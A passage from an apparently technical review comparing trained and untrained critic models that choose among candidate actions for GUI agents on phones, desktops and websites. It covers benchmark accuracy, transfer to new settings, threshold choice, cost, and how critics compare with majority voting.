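Some of the improvement for Qwen2.5-VL-3B may come from the critic rejecting badly formatted answers, which doesn't require judging whether a step is correct. On Fan and colleagues' six other step-level test sets, the scoring program couldn't read an action in 17% to 43% of this agent's answers, depending on the set, because they were in the wrong format. Replacing unreadable answers with the first well-formed candidate raised the agent's average step success from 46.7% to 50.4%.

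The click checker from *GUI-Actor* made both GUI-R1 agents worse, even though its training data included websites, because it was trained to match clicks to described elements rather than to judge whether a click was a good next step in a task. It also gave every typing action a score of zero, but scoring the position of typing actions instead didn't help.

### Results by platform on OS-Critic Bench

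Wu and colleagues trained their critic, OS-Oracle-7B, on all three platforms and compared it with others on their human-labelled test. The percentages imply 438 phone steps, 152 desktop steps and 148 website steps:

| Critic | Phones | Desktops | Websites | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | 58.45% | 61.18% | 54.73% | 58.27% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.13% | 59.21% | 60.81% | 59.49% |
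| OS-Oracle-7B | 70.78% | 65.79% | 62.16% | 68.02% |
| GPT-5 | 69.18% | 73.68% | 59.46% | 68.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.30% | 74.34% | 64.19% | 66.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.26% | 67.11% | 66.22% | 67.62% |

OS-Oracle-7B improved most on phones, which supplied 58% of its training data. It judged 54 more phone steps correctly than its base model, compared with 7 more desktop steps and 11 more website steps. The phone steps come from the test portions of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, and the training data included AndroidControl recordings, so this part of the test is the most similar to what the model was trained on.

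The test doesn't show whether OS-Oracle-7B works with other agents, because Qwen2.5-VL 7B proposed every action in it. Qwen2.5-VL 7B is also the base model of both trained critics in the table.

GUI-Critic-R1 judged only 3 more phone steps correctly than its base model, 3 fewer desktop steps and 9 more website steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this small improvement to the narrow coverage and small size of its training data, but narrow coverage should have led to a gain on phones and little elsewhere.

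On the 656 phone steps in its developers' own test, by contrast, training had raised the critic's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.2%. Both tests use the same platform, so the steps must differ in some other way that matters. In the developers' test, a critic could do well partly by recognising which actions came from agents, which doesn't help on OS-Critic Bench. The benchmark's experts also accepted valid alternative routes. Either difference could remove most of the gain, and someone who looked only at the developers' test would expect a much larger improvement than the critic showed on OS-Critic Bench.

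### Why critics lose accuracy in new settings

The size and variety of the training data matter. V-Droid kept improving in unseen apps as its dataset grew, and ICM-r2, trained on about 352,000 examples, helped agents on websites more than GUI-Critic-R1, trained on about 11,000. Those two critics also differ in training method and in whether they write out their reasoning, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of the gap.

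Unfamiliar layouts seem to matter less than expected for recognising a named element. ICM's gains for Qwen2.5-VL on ScreenSpotV2 were nearly as large on desktops as on phones. Layouts probably matter more when the critic has to predict what the click will do. A critic trained on phones can recognise the word "Checkout" on a website but may not predict that the site requires a delivery date first.

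Action formats cause a different kind of failure. Multimodal-Mind2Web has a "select" operation for drop-down menus, which ICM's format lacks, so Fan and colleagues presented these actions to ICM-r2 as typing. GAIA's published action list also has no action for ending a task. Fan and colleagues found that stopping too early was the most common of the GUI-R1-3B mistakes that Jev corrected on GUI-Odyssey. A critic trained on few examples of this mistake would be less useful to that agent, even if it judged clicks well.

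Some apparent transfer failures may be conversion errors. If a developer forgets to reverse the scroll directions when moving to a new dataset, the critic will reject good scrolls and approve bad ones. A simple check is to convert a few dozen recorded correct actions of each type and see whether the critic accepts most of them. If it rejects nearly all the scrolls but accepts the clicks, the conversion is probably wrong.

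A new base rate is easier to deal with, because the developer can choose a new threshold without retraining the critic, and this takes little data. When Fan and colleagues chose Jev's thresholds using 100 randomly selected tasks, average step success was 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than when they used all 1,016. None of the thresholds chosen from these random samples did worse than the agent alone.

Thresholds can carry over from one agent to another. In live tests on AndroidWorld, Fan and colleagues used the thresholds they had chosen for GUI-R1-3B with two other agents, and Jev still beat a majority vote with both. The 95% confidence interval for its lead was 6.6 to 13.5 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.9 to 11.5 points with Qwen3-VL-8B. But a new threshold can't help a critic that ranks the candidates badly. With GUI-R1-3B on the six step-level test sets, GUI-Critic-R1 scored a correct candidate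 above an incorrect one from the same step only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What training adds over a strong untrained judge

Training can make a small model judge steps about as well as a much stronger model from the same period. On the 738 steps in OS-Critic Bench, OS-Oracle-7B judged one fewer correctly than GPT-5. It did better than GPT-5 on phones and worse on desktops. Its base model, without the training, scored ten points lower.

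That comparison is dated because GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are all more than a year old. A developer who prompts a general model can switch to a better one when it comes out, while a trained 7-billion-parameter critic stays as accurate as it was when its training ended.

Outside their training data, the older trained critics have little or no advantage over models that weren't trained as critics. On the website steps of GUI-Critic-Test, GUI-Critic-R1 was 63.1% accurate. Several commercial models not trained as critics scored between 62.9% and 68.5%, and Jev scored 81.8%. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.7 points higher than ICM-r2 with one agent and 0.8 and 2.4 points lower with the other two.

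A bigger general model isn't always a better judge, and the way a developer obtains its score may matter as much as its general ability. Qwen3-VL-235B did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version with all three agents on Multimodal-Mind2Web, perhaps because it had to state its probability as a number and gave many candidates the same one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent frontier model that Fan and colleagues used as a judge, also had to state its probability as a number. With GUI-R1-3B on GUI-Odyssey, step success was 41.5% when Claude scored the candidates and 44.4% when Jev did.

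Jev is "untrained" only in that Fan and colleagues gave it no examples of their own. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, built it to return probabilities for decisions, and its training data might have included public recordings like these. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of its success, though, because the screens in Fan and colleagues' live tests didn't exist until the agent reached them.

Cost doesn't clearly favour a trained critic either. Fan and colleagues measured the cost of scoring the candidates for 1,000 steps:

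| Judge | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 39 minutes on one GPU |
| ICM-r2 | 63 minutes on one GPU |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 67 minutes on one GPU |
| Jev | $0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | $3.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $34.93 |

If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, ICM-r2 costs about $2.10, which is more than Jev but far less than Claude. A critic like ICM still has the advantage of running on the developer's own hardware, so phone screenshots, which often contain private messages or bank details, don't have to go to another company. The developer can also retrain it on labelled steps from an unusual app.

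Better agents make it harder for any judge to beat a simple vote. Fan and colleagues repeated their tests with Qwen3-VL-235B as the agent:

| How the system chooses | Six step-level test sets | Multimodal-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Region vote | 72.7% | 60.7% |
| Jev | 73.0% | 60.9% |

The region vote achieved nearly all of Jev's improvement with almost no extra computation. With the much weaker GUI-R1-3B, the vote achieved only about a quarter of Jev's improvement on the same six test sets (1.2 points out of 4.7). A strong agent's samples probably agree on the right action more often, so counting them works almost as well as judging them.

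A developer could test whether a trained critic is still worth having by collecting candidate actions from a current agent in apps outside the critic's training data. ICM-r2, a region vote and a current frontier model would each choose among the candidates, and people would label the results. The test should include deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to undo. If all eight candidates would delete the wrong file, a vote will still choose one, while a critic can reject them all.
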